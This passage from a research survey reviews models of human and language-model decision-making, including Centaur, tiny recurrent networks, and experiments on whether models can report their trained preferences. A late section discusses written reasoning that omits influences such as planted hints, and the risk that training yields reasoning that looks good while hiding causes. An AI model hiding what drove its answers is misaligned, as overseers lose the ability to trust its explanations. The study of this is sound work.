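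Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the program for people represents their average behaviour. Suppose half the players always repeat their last move and the other half always play the move that beats their last one. Every player would be perfectly predictable, but a program with one fixed set of bonuses for everyone would give each of those moves a probability of one half. The researchers fitted the program to all the players' data together because most people played only one game. They suspect that expert players would model their opponents in more sophisticated ways.

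A literal reading of the programs is even less plausible for the language models. Each round was a separate request, and only the written record carried over. The program that models Gemini adjusts a table of values kept from the previous round, but Gemini itself cannot have done so. Gemini may have worked out similar counts from the record each time, or found the bot's rule by reasoning in words.

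Wang and colleagues call their programs hypotheses and say they may not correspond to the actual causes of behaviour. They suggest looking inside language models for signs of the proposed mechanisms. GPT OSS 120B would be the easiest of the four to start with, because anyone can download it. Researchers could train probes to read the opponent's move frequencies from its activations, then change those activations and see whether its next move changes as the program predicts.

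### Very small networks as models of choice

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, tried to get a readable model by making the network smaller. Their networks often had only one to four units, each storing one number from one choice to the next. They fitted these networks to eight datasets from people, monkeys, rats and mice doing tasks in which the best choice changes over time.

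In one task, two monkeys chose between an option that gave a reward 70 per cent of the time and one that did so 30 per cent of the time, and these rates swapped without warning. A two-unit network predicted the monkeys' choices best. Across all the animal data, the small networks outperformed more than 30 versions of classical cognitive models. Networks usually needed 5 to 20 units for human data, although those with 2 to 4 still outperformed classical models that tracked the same number of quantities.

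A one-unit network is easy to study because its entire state can be expressed as a preference between the two options:

L = ln(probability of A / probability of B)

At L = 0 the monkey is equally likely to choose either option. The researchers plotted how L changes after each choice and result. Suppose the monkey prefers A, chooses it and gets nothing. If it only learns the value of each option, repeated failures move L towards 0. If it knows that one option must be better, every failure of A is also evidence for B, so L can fall below 0. The network fitted to one monkey behaved more as if it were only learning the value of each option.

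Ji-An and colleagues also found a pattern in a two-unit network that the classical models had missed. When a choice went unrewarded, its value moved towards the value of the other option instead of towards zero. They added this pattern as a rule to an ordinary value-learning formula, which then predicted the monkey's choices better than versions with the usual kind of forgetting and almost as well as the network.

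These networks have more adjustable numbers than classical models and need more data. They need between 500 and 3,000 choices per subject to predict better than classical models, but each person in the human experiments made only 150 to 200. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large network on everyone's choices, labeling each choice with the person who made it, and then trained a tiny network to copy the large network's probabilities for one person. The same method might produce a separate model of each rock-paper-scissors player, most of whom played one game of about 300 rounds.

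To test whether their method could recover a known strategy, the researchers also fitted networks to the choices of simulated choosers. The best networks predicted those choices as well as the true models did and needed the same number of stored quantities. AlphaEvolve could be tested in a similar way, because the rules of all 15 bots are known. If a search on an adaptive bot's moves produced a program with the wrong kind of memory, there would be less reason to trust the programs for people and Gemini.

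Ji-An and colleagues then examined an artificial network trained to earn as many rewards as possible. Plots of its preferences looked like those of a chooser working out which outcome was currently more likely to bring a reward. Earlier researchers had interpreted the same kind of network as using a map of where each action leads to work out the action's value. Even the description that matched the plots wasn't exact, since two different histories could leave the network with the same preference but lead it to respond differently to the next result.

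## Centaur: a language model trained to choose as people do

Ji-An and colleagues kept their networks tiny so that people could read them, and each network learned a single task. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, instead trained one very large language model on the results of 160 psychology experiments and called it Centaur. Like the formulas fitted to clinicians, Centaur is a surrogate for people. Binz and colleagues hope it will lead towards a unified theory of cognition, a single account of how people learn, remember, plan and decide. Critics reply that a model can predict people's choices without revealing anything about how people make them.

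### Ten million choices in plain text

The training data, called Psych-101, contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. The researchers rewrote every experiment as text, with one document per participant's session containing the instructions, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. In an experiment on learning categories, for example, the text might record that the participant saw a small white triangle, pressed R and learned that R was correct.

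Centaur is built on Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Training left those parameters unchanged and adjusted a set of added ones to make the recorded choices more probable. The added parameters amount to 0.15 per cent of the total, which is still about ten for every choice in the data.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. Before each choice, Centaur received a record of the person's session up to that point and gave a probability for every possible response. The table shows the published results converted into the geometric-mean score that Wang and colleagues used for their rock-paper-scissors programs, where higher is better.

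| Test | Centaur | Llama | Established cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Slot-machine task with a third machine | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.19 | 0.15 | none |

Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the cognitive models in all but one experiment. But the researchers gave each cognitive model the same parameters for every participant, while Centaur could adapt its predictions to a person based on the session so far. Fitting the cognitive models to each person might have narrowed the gap.

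The second row concerns the two-step task, which psychologists use to study planning. In the usual version, a player picks one of two spaceships and looks for treasure where it lands. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other one. Suppose a ship flies to the other ship's planet and the player finds treasure there. Someone who just repeats successful choices will pick the same ship again, but someone who considers where each ship usually flies will pick the other ship, because it is more likely to reach that planet. Psych-101 includes the spaceship version but not the magic carpet version that the researchers used for this test.

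The slot-machine test had three machines, but the cognitive model came from an experiment with two. It barely beat giving all three equal chances, which would score 0.33, so it was an easy baseline. The reasoning result is also weaker than it looks. The questions came from the Law School Admission Test, which usually offers five answers. If these questions did too, giving each answer an equal chance would score 0.20, slightly better than Centaur.

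Predicting the next choice in a real session is also easier than producing a whole session, because the model sees the person's actual earlier choices. Binz and colleagues therefore had Centaur play some games using its own earlier choices instead. With two slot machines, it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored the less familiar machine about as much as they did. In the two-step task, some of its sessions looked like planning, some like repeating rewarded choices, and some like a mixture, as people's sessions do.

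The researchers also compared Centaur with brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. They predicted activity in each brain region from weighted sums of Centaur's activations, and these predictions were better than those from Llama's activations. A second comparison used scans of five people reading sentences. Centaur's advantage there was tiny, an average of 0.007 in the correlation, and not statistically significant at any single layer.

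### A better formula for choosing bicycles

Centaur also helped the researchers improve a model that people can read. In one experiment, participants chose between two products, such as bicycles, after seeing whether four experts of differing reliability had rated each one good or bad. Earlier researchers had considered three strategies: adding up the ratings with fixed weights for reliability, counting the good ratings, or following the most reliable expert who favoured one product over the other.

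Binz and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the participants' choices. It suggested, among other things, that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. A formula for this strategy fitted better than the other three, with an AIC of 181.7. AIC measures misfit, with a penalty for adjustable parameters, so lower is better. Centaur's AIC was 72.5, which showed that the formula was missing something predictable in the choices.

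To find out what, the researchers looked at the ten choices where Centaur's advantage over the formula was largest. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings but the approval of a more reliable expert. The researchers then replaced the strict tie-break with a blend:

score = σ × expert points + (1 − σ) × number of good ratings

A good rating earns 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.125 expert points, from the most reliable expert to the least. Suppose only the most reliable expert likes bicycle A, and only the two least reliable like bicycle B. The tie-break formula ranks B higher because it has two good ratings to A's one. With σ at 0.8, the blend ranks A higher, with a score of 1 to B's 0.7. The blend's AIC was 71.7, about the same as Centaur's.

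Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine simple strategies instead of adding up weighted ratings. Their formula can't support this conclusion, because it is a weighted sum. With σ at 0.8, it gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and a person who added ratings with those weights would make exactly the same choices. Hoffman's two equivalent formulas posed the same problem. The comparison is evidence against the one set of weights that the earlier researchers had fixed in advance (0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6), but not against weighted addition in general.

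### Taking away the instructions

Centaur might predict well by continuing patterns in the text, without using what the task is about. Xie and Zhu (2025) raised this possibility in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* after finding that Centaur still beat the cognitive models when the instructions lacked crucial information. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) then made larger changes to the four tasks on which Centaur had matched people best.

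Liu and Ding removed the instructions in one version of the tasks and, in another, replaced them with an order always to output the letter J. (Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives the order as "Please choose option A", but that isn't the paper's wording.) In both versions, Centaur still predicted people's original choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks. In a third version, Liu and Ding kept only the sequence of choices, and Centaur still outperformed the cognitive models on two of the four. They infer that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

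The order to output J is weak evidence for this. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what participants do, not to obey instructions. In the altered text, the participant is told to output J every time, but the recorded responses don't follow that order. Anyone predicting the next response would be right to expect the same pattern to continue.

The sequence of bare choices is better evidence. A high score on those two tasks evidently doesn't require any information about the problem the person was facing. But people tend to repeat or alternate their choices, so a model that learns this has learned something about people. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, which means it used some of what Liu and Ding removed.

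Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test on fourteen smaller models they had trained on Psych-101. Across 27 experiments, they kept people's choices but hid the content of what they saw and the feedback they received. This removed 75.7 per cent of what the models had gained from training and left them predicting worse than chance. Changing the order of the trials made no difference when the trials were independent, but it did when earlier responses determined later trials.

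So these models can't have relied on choice history alone. But the texts with hidden content were unlike anything in the training data, which may explain some of the drop. Oh and Gobet copied the Centaur method to build their models, so their results are only indirect evidence about Centaur itself.

### A memory for 256 digits

*Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers et al., 2025) makes three objections: nobody has severely tested Centaur on the effects that psychologists use to decide between theories, it lacks basic human limits, and even if Centaur had those limits, its successful predictions wouldn't explain anything.

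In *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, O'Grady (2025) reports that tests of the second objection found Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. The model could also be prompted to give a reaction time of one millisecond.

The memory result is more serious than the reaction time, which is presumably a number that the model wrote rather than the time it took. Centaur has the digits in its input, like a person with the list on paper, so it doesn't face the human limit that a theory of short-term memory has to explain. Binz and colleagues had used a different method for response times, calculating how evenly Centaur spread its probability over the possible responses. This predicted how long people took better than the same calculation with Llama or the cognitive models.

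The objection about severe tests is partly fair, since Binz and colleagues simulated whole sessions for only a few tasks. The third objection is purely an argument. Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock that shows the same correct time as an analogue one. Taking the digital clock apart would teach us nothing about the analogue clock's gears.

### Behaviour without cognition

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) develop that argument without new experiments. They call Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". In their view, a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms that rule out some results. No serious theory allows memories to become more available as time passes, or people to remember long lists better than short ones. Orr and colleagues think the Centaur method could fit data with either pattern.

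They are probably right, though they didn't try it. The closest existing result is from Binz and colleagues, who found that Centaur predicted people's moves in economic games with 64 per cent accuracy, but an artificial player's with only 35 per cent. This shows that Centaur learned something specific to people from its training data. It doesn't settle the matter, because the same training on artificial players might have taught Centaur their habits just as easily.

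Orr and colleagues also point out that the people in Psych-101 mostly did not do the same experiments as Centaur. In a go/no-go task, a person has to respond quickly to one signal and hold back at another. The written version has no time pressure, and Binz and colleagues never gave it to people. Testing people on it would be a fairly easy way to find out how much the translation into text changes the task.

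In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) combine an argument with an experiment. They describe an *ascription fallacy*, the mistake of using a theory of human performance to explain a machine's performance because the machine performs like a person. Their framework, LAPITHS, rates a system on how well it performs, how general it is, and how closely its structure resembles the human one.

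In the experiment, researchers gave other language models written information about the two-step task but didn't train them on it. These models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Models without special training also matched the brain scans well. This was a single task, and a non-significant difference doesn't prove that two models are equally good. But if models that nobody trained on human choices can achieve even a rough match with Centaur's predictions, those predictions are poor evidence that Centaur works like a person.

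### The authors' answer

Binz and colleagues expected a hostile reception. They recall that the researchers who first proposed unified models of cognition feared an "attack of the killer bees" from established fields. Those researchers suggested testing such models on ten experiments, a cognitive decathlon, and Binz and colleagues say Centaur had won the equivalent of sixteen decathlons. This addresses doubts about Centaur's breadth, but not about how it reaches its choices. In 2026, Live Science asked the team about Liu and Ding's results, but they had not responded by the time of publication.

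Binz and Schulz, who both worked on Centaur, have since responded to the main complaint about it by building a different model, CORE. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026), they call Centaur a black box and describe a good fit to human choices as "necessary but not sufficient" for a model of cognition. They built CORE from mechanisms that psychologists had already proposed, and it has roughly a hundred-thousandth as many parameters as Centaur.

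CORE turns the text of a session into speech sounds and passes them through several layers of memory. At each step, a layer

1. lets its old associations fade,
2. retrieves what those associations predict for the current input,
3. stores the difference between the input and the prediction, and
4. passes on whatever it retrieves for the current context.

The third step resembles the update in the rock-paper-scissors programs. When Binz and Schulz removed the stack of layers, the fading or the use of prediction errors, CORE predicted people less well.

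On new sessions, CORE predicted choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. The comparison may have favoured CORE, which was trained on Psych-201, a newer collection that includes experiments missing from Psych-101. In a fairer comparison, CORE did better than a standard network of matched size in all 62 studies.

Binz and Schulz then simulated whole experiments and checked for the effects that the original researchers had reported, which is close to what Bowers and colleagues had asked for. CORE reproduced 50 of the 67 effects. It did worst on language and social judgement, where it reproduced 7 of 12, probably because it contains no information about the world beyond the experiments. Llama's general knowledge gives Centaur an advantage there.

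CORE proposes specific mechanisms that researchers can test and potentially disprove. This answers Orr and colleagues better than anything in the original paper. So far, the main evidence for these mechanisms is that they improve predictions. Prediction errors might help a network like this fit human choices even if people don't store them in memory.

### What a good predictor of people is good for

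Oh and Gobet accept that models trained like Centaur are "not theories of cognition" and suggest using them to estimate a *noise ceiling*, the best score that any model could reach given how much people's choices vary. A theory that scores far below the ceiling leaves more to explain, and a psychologist whose theory reaches it can stop adding parameters. The predictor doesn't have to work like a person for this use, but the experiment has to be similar to those it was trained on. On new participants in the Psych-101 experiments, all fourteen of Oh and Gobet's models beat the best model without special training, but on new experiments only three did.

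The bicycle study also used Centaur to find the choices that a formula predicted wrongly. The researchers then tested the new formula on what people had chosen, so a mistake by Centaur would have wasted some of their time but would not have made a bad formula look good. Wang and colleagues' program search could use a predictor in the same way, to find the moves that a short program fails to predict.

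Using Centaur in place of people is riskier. Binz and colleagues suggest trying out experiments on it first, to find designs with large effects or to estimate how many participants a study needs. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) evaluated both the choices it predicts and the behaviour it generates, and concluded that it is not yet a reliable synthetic participant. Pilot studies are most useful for new designs, but for those there are no human data to check Centaur against. A psychologist who used it to choose the length of a word list for a memory experiment could end up with a list too long for any human participant to remember.

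## Asking a model with known preferences why it chose

Researchers can ask people how they make decisions, and they can ask language models the same questions. A model that picks a flat can say that it cared most about location. Like a fitted formula, this answer describes a decision process and may be wrong. *Report accuracy* is how well someone's statements about their own decisions match those decisions. To measure it, researchers need to know what influenced the decisions without relying on the statements. This is difficult with people, but researchers can train preferences into a language model and then ask it about them.

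### When people explain their own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. They cited experiments that changed what people did but not what they said about themselves.

In one of these experiments, people who feared snakes looked at slides while listening to sounds they believed were their own heartbeat. The sounds sped up when a slide warned of an electric shock but stayed steady for pictures of snakes. Afterwards, these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who had heard the same sounds but didn't think they were heartbeats. Yet when researchers asked how much snakes frightened them, they didn't report any less fear. In another experiment, people wrote essays against their own opinions and moved towards the view they had defended. When researchers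 asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had already held their new opinion.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly have caused it. If a woman says she took a flat because it was sunny, she may be relying on the common belief that people like sunny flats. Her explanation will be right if sunlight did influence her, but it won't come from observing her own thinking. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) disputed this account. It called their review of earlier research selective and argued that participants may have responded to cues about what the experimenters expected.

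In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to test people's explanations of choices they had not made. Participants looked at pairs of faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenters sometimes secretly switched the faces and gave participants the one they had rejected. Participants often failed to notice, and gave reasons for choosing it. The researchers called this *choice blindness*. According to the British Psychological Society, later interviews confirmed that participants had missed the switch and were not just afraid to mention it. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Hall, Johansson and colleagues presented the method as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they thought psychologists had often cited but hardly followed up.

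People who explain a choice they never made must be inventing at least part of the explanation, but this doesn't show that they also invent explanations for the choices they did make.

### People who know their attribute weights

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had each participant make 100 choices, either between homes to rent or between films, and then say how much weight they had given to each of nine attributes. The researchers also fitted attribute weights to each person's choices. The average correlation between the fitted and reported weights was .80 and .86 in two studies of homes and .57 in a study of films.

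Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone chooses by adding up weighted attributes. Morris and colleagues also tested shortcuts, such as considering only one attribute, and found that only 40 per cent of participants used the full weighted sum. About half the participants in the home studies used a single attribute. Anyone who correctly named that attribute got a correlation close to 1, which raised the average. Without these people, the average correlations were .75 and .82 for homes and .52 for films, so most of the accuracy remained.

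People were less accurate about how they had chosen. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17 per cent for random guessing.

Participants could have inferred their weights from their remembered choices, as an outsider could. The researchers therefore showed each participant's choices to an observer, who tried to infer that participant's weights. The observers' correlations were lower than the participants' by an average of .17 for homes and .25 for films, even though only the observers earned more for greater accuracy. People evidently knew something about their preferences that their choices did not reveal. They may have observed themselves choosing, or they may have remembered a long-standing preference, such as a dislike of traffic noise.

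These results surprised specialists. When Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted a correlation of .44 on average, and only three predicted .80.

Nisbett and Wilson could still be right about the experiments they reviewed, because the participants had no reason to suspect that a fake heartbeat had affected them. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, listed every attribute on the screen and told people beforehand to pay attention to how they chose.

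### A hundred characters with random tastes

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Self-Interpretability* on two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They first gave the models preferences by training them to choose on behalf of 100 characters. For example, Macbeth always chose between flats, and Thor always chose between refrigerators.

Each character's options differed in five attributes, and the researchers gave each one a random weight between −100 and 100. A character preferred the option with the higher weighted sum. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for floor area and 40 for ceiling height, and two flats differ only in these attributes, each scaled from 0 to 1.

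| | Floor area | Ceiling height | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 0.9 | 0.5 | −80 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.5 = −52 |
| Flat B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −80 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.3 = −4 |

Macbeth takes flat B, although most people would prefer the larger flat with the higher ceiling. The training text described the two flats and gave his choice but not his weights. Both models trained on 50 such choices for each character, 5,000 in total.

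The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind these choices. The estimates correlated with the target weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o mini, so both models had learned the preferences fairly well.

In separate conversations, the researchers showed the models more pairs of options and asked how heavily they were weighting each attribute. They did this ten times per character and averaged the answers. The reported weights correlated with the recovered ones at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o mini, so the reports accounted for a little over a quarter of the variation in the weights. The match was far from perfect, but the training had included no examples of such reports.

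A model could also give accurate reports without having any special knowledge of its preferences, so the researchers added several controls.

| Other ways to give an accurate report | Control |
|---|---|
| Guess what most people would like | Random weights, as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones |
| Rely on tastes left over from before the training | The same questions put to the original models |
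| Read its earlier choices and infer the weights | Choices and reports in separate conversations |
| State a choice first and then explain it | A request for the weights alone, without the choice |

The second control is necessary because the models had not learned the random preferences perfectly. If they kept some ordinary preferences, a common-sense answer could have been partly right. But the original models' answers correlated with the trained models' weights at only .10 for GPT-4o and −.01 for GPT-4o mini, so common sense explains very little of the result.

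Plunkett and colleagues also compared the reports with the weights recovered from the model's choices, not with the target weights. If a model trained to dislike large flats ignored size when choosing, the accurate report would be that size didn't matter.

### Training models to report more accurately

In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the correct weights for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50. They then swapped the two groups and averaged the results. The correlations rose to .74 for GPT-4o and .75 for GPT-4o mini.

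This training used the target weights as the correct answers, even though the models' actual weights differed slightly. Those differences probably reflected ordinary tastes, so training on the actual weights might have taught the models to guess from common sense.

The researchers also tested 100 new characters for whom the models had learned no random preferences. For example, a model had to use its own idea of which cereal Jean Valjean, the hero of *Les Misérables*, would prefer. Training on the original characters raised the correlation between reports and choices from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o mini.

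Plunkett and colleagues conclude that the training improved the models' ability to explain their decisions more generally. But this last test is less well controlled because the weights are no longer random, so the same common sense about Jean Valjean could produce both the choices and the reports.

Some of the improvement may also come from learning how to use the scale. Suppose the weights in a model's choices are 60, −60, 20 and −20, but it takes "how heavily" to mean importance and reports 60, 60, 20 and 20. The size of every weight is reported correctly, yet the correlation between reports and weights is 0. Learning to put a minus sign on dislikes would raise it to 1. Scoring signs and sizes separately would show how much of the gain this explains.

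The trained models' correlations are close to the .80 that Morris and colleagues found in one of their home studies, and Plunkett and colleagues infer that models can report their weights about as accurately as people. But the human figure averages correlations calculated separately for each person, while the figure for models comes from one correlation across all the characters' attributes. Many of the people also had the easier task of naming a single attribute.

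### Good choices with bad reports

Outsiders cannot examine GPT-4o's internals, so in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the first experiment with Qwen3, a family of open models. They trained only a small set of added parameters, as Binz and colleagues did with Centaur. They used "faithfulness" to mean that a report is accurate, and "grounding" to mean that it arises from the process it describes. For example, the model's report about Macbeth's choice of flat is grounded if the same information about his tastes produces both the choice and the report.

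Five models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well, with correlations of about .9 with the target weights. Before this training, all but the smallest could report their weights better than chance, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. After learning random preferences, only the largest model began to recover this accuracy in its reports. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with their weights, which the researchers could not fully explain.

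They then tried 15 combinations of training settings for the largest model and studied the best one at two points in its training.

| Training steps | Choices against target weights | Reports against weights in choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | .82 | .25 |
| 3,000 | .92 | .83 |

The model was trained only on choices, but its reports also became accurate, long after its choices did. A model can therefore choose well and still describe its preferences poorly. The researchers had selected these settings partly for report accuracy, so the result shows that accurate reports can emerge without special training, but not how often they do. In a similar search with another family of models, Gemma 4, some training runs of the largest model also produced accurate reports, but the choices and reports improved together.

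### Where a preference has to be

The researchers looked for a difference between the two copies of the 32-billion-parameter model that could explain why only one of them reported accurately. Each of the model's 64 layers had its own added parameters. The researchers removed these one layer at a time, starting from the first layer in one test and from the last in another, and measured how the model's choices and reports changed. The changes came five or six layers earlier in the accurate copy than in the inaccurate one, which suggests that the accurate copy stored its preferences earlier in the network.

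Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model's ability to report a new preference depends on which layers store it. A language model already has layers that put many kinds of information into words. If the preference is stored after those layers, it can still affect the choice but comes too late to affect the report.

A test with the 14-billion-parameter model supports this idea. When the researchers trained added parameters in all 40 of its layers, its reports were inaccurate. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers and froze the rest, its reports were much more accurate and it still chose well. Training fewer parameters can't by itself explain the improvement, because report accuracy was about zero or negative when the researchers froze the early layers and trained only later ones.

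### Comparing how a model chooses and reports

A model's report of why it made a choice can be accurate even if the report and the choice come from different processes. Nisbett and Wilson thought this was true of people's correct explanations. Atkinson and colleagues therefore checked whether models that reported accurately used the same parts of the network to choose and to report.

They estimated how much each added part contributed to each task. Suppose a model has three such parts and its reports could follow either of two patterns.

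| Part | Importance for choosing | Importance for reporting, first pattern | Importance for reporting, second pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The researchers compared such lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists in the same proportions and 0 for lists with nothing in common. The choosing pattern has a similarity of 0.94 with the first reporting pattern but 0.06 with the second.

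The researchers did this for 32 pairs of models. In each pair, both models learned the same new character from the same data. One started from the inaccurate copy at 1,000 steps and the other from the accurate copy at 3,000. They kept only pairs in which both models chose well but one had a report accuracy below .3 and the other above .9.

The average similarity was 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that didn't. In the accurate models, the parts that mattered most for both tasks were in layer 38. In the inaccurate models, layer 38 also mattered most for reports, but layer 49 mattered most for choices. One would expect this pattern if preferences stored in late layers come too late to affect the report.

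These importance scores are estimates, so the researchers also tested causal effects directly. They ranked a model's added parts by importance for one task, switched on only the most important ones, and tested the model on the other task. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the original effect. This is stronger evidence than the similarity scores provide that choosing and reporting depend on some of the same parts.

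The 32 pairs are not fully independent, because every accurate reporter started from the same trained copy and every inaccurate one started from the same earlier copy. Any other difference between those two copies could also appear in all 32 pairs. When the researchers instead compared the 100 characters within the earlier copy, similarity correlated only weakly with report accuracy (.197).

The similarity scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters also overlap, so a researcher couldn't rely on a low score to reject one model's report. The method does have the advantage that nobody needs to understand what the report says.

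### What would make a report introspective

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection. One, *privileged access*, requires a report to depend on something inside the model that the input does not reveal. The other, *second-order computation*, requires something in the model to represent the model's own processing, not just take part in it. A simple program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeded some limit might always be right, but it would not be introspecting.

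They tested whether earlier claims of introspection met these conditions. In one earlier study, Ji-An and other researchers used a language model's activations to calculate labels for sentences. They showed the model some labeled sentences and asked it to label new ones. It did better than chance, which seemed to show that it could read its own activations.

Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict labels of this kind from the words' initial representations, before any layer had processed them. It did at least as well as the language model. In another test, they scrambled the training data so that the labels no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, and the language model did barely better than always guessing the more common label. The language model could therefore have succeeded in the original task without access to its internal states.

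In another experiment, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey did give models something that was not in the input. He added a pattern representing a concept to a Claude model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected "thought". It sometimes did, with few false alarms. Singh and colleagues repeated this with open models but added a condition in which only the text was unusual. For example, they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but didn't change its activations.

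Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could often detect injected thoughts, but they also reported them when only the text had changed. When Singh and colleagues added "text manipulation" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish it from an injected thought. The models may have noticed only that something was odd. The researchers do not conclude that language models can't introspect, and they could not test the version of Claude that Lindsey used.

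The work by Plunkett and colleagues has been called "the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature". Its use of random weights and separate conversations makes it good evidence of privileged access, at least compared with an observer who sees only one conversation. An observer who could ask for many choices could work out the weights, as the researchers themselves did.

It is still unclear whether the second condition holds. Training on Macbeth's choices may have taught the model a fact, such as "Macbeth dislikes large flats", which it later recalls. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and don't claim that the models were looking inward. People might also report their preferences from memory, for example by recalling that they hate traffic noise.

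The later results from inside Qwen3 do not settle this question either. If the same stored fact influences both a choice and a report, the report is grounded, but the network need not represent its own processing. A grounded report is useful to someone who wants to know why the model picked the smaller flat, even if it is not strictly introspective.

Even a grounded report of attribute weights describes only part of the decision process. Atkinson and colleagues take good choice performance to guarantee that the actual process is close to linear, but a weighted sum can also match the choices of a process like the tie-break program. Morris and colleagues asked people which method they had used, whereas the models only had to give five numbers. Those numbers also described simple preferences that researchers had trained into them, so models may be much worse at explaining decisions that depend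 on context or on many competing considerations.

### Reports about passing states

Preferences stored in a model's parameters last from one conversation to the next. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, instead tested whether models could report something that happened during a single answer. He changed the activations of eight open models and asked them whether anything in their computation had changed. As a control, he asked the same question without changing anything.

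Across more than 78,000 measurements, no model did better than chance at detecting whether Ferrara had changed something. Yet a probe could detect the changes from the activations of two models, with 75 and 95.8 per cent accuracy. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence was lower when there had been a change. A model that Ferrara trained to detect such changes was almost perfect. The untrained models therefore had the information, but their answers did not reflect it.

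Asking a model about its state can also change that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were on a scale from 0 to 9. They used probes to measure related patterns in the models' activations before the question and just as each model began to answer.

The ratings were only weakly related to probe readings taken before the question. Even in the cases with a clear positive relationship, those readings explained on average only 2 per cent of the variation in ratings, compared with 13.6 per cent for readings taken afterwards. A question about the length of the previous answer disturbed the readings as much as a question about feelings did. The ratings therefore mostly reflect the model's state after the question, rather than its state during the conversation. The random-preference experiments are less vulnerable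 to this problem because a question cannot change preferences stored in a model's parameters.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers may take this reasoning as an explanation. Researchers can test the explanation by adding a hint to the question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the explanation has left out a cause. Haiku's mistaken account of how it added two numbers had a similar omission, although Haiku gave that account after answering.

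*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper that Plunkett and colleagues cite, reported that written reasoning does not always reveal what influenced an answer. In a 2026 summary of such studies, Ferrara went further, saying that written reasoning systematically misrepresents the causes of models' behaviour. He also cited a reverse case, in which DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contained politically sensitive information that its final answers left out. Researchers can measure how often reasoning omits an influence only when they know about that influence, for example because they planted a hint. The rate from one such test may not apply to other influences.

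A model that leaves an influence out of its written reasoning might still be able to name it if asked. Studies of written reasoning usually test what a model mentions without prompting, while Plunkett and colleagues asked directly about each attribute. Reasoning in writing first may also help a model report accurately. When Atkinson and colleagues let their largest Qwen3 model reason before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, without the early drop. They tried this with only one training run.

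Training a model to write more honest reasoning is risky, because it may learn to produce text that looks good while hiding what influenced it. Plunkett and colleagues suggest training it to report accurately on its decisions instead, in the hope that its reasoning will improve too. They also propose adapting their method to measure how closely a model's written reasoning matches its decisions. If a model wrote that Macbeth had chosen a flat for its high ceilings, researchers could check how much ceiling height had affected his choices.

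## Whether behaving as if one chooses is enough for choosing

The researchers who trained a language model to pick flats for Macbeth described its choices as they would a person's. Philosophers disagree about whether such descriptions can be literally true of a machine. Some hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well. Others reply that a system with the wrong inner workings can behave as if it chooses without choosing anything. If the first group is right, a surrogate model that predicts a system well in terms of its goals may be enough evidence that the system has goals.

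### Attributing beliefs and desires to predict behaviour

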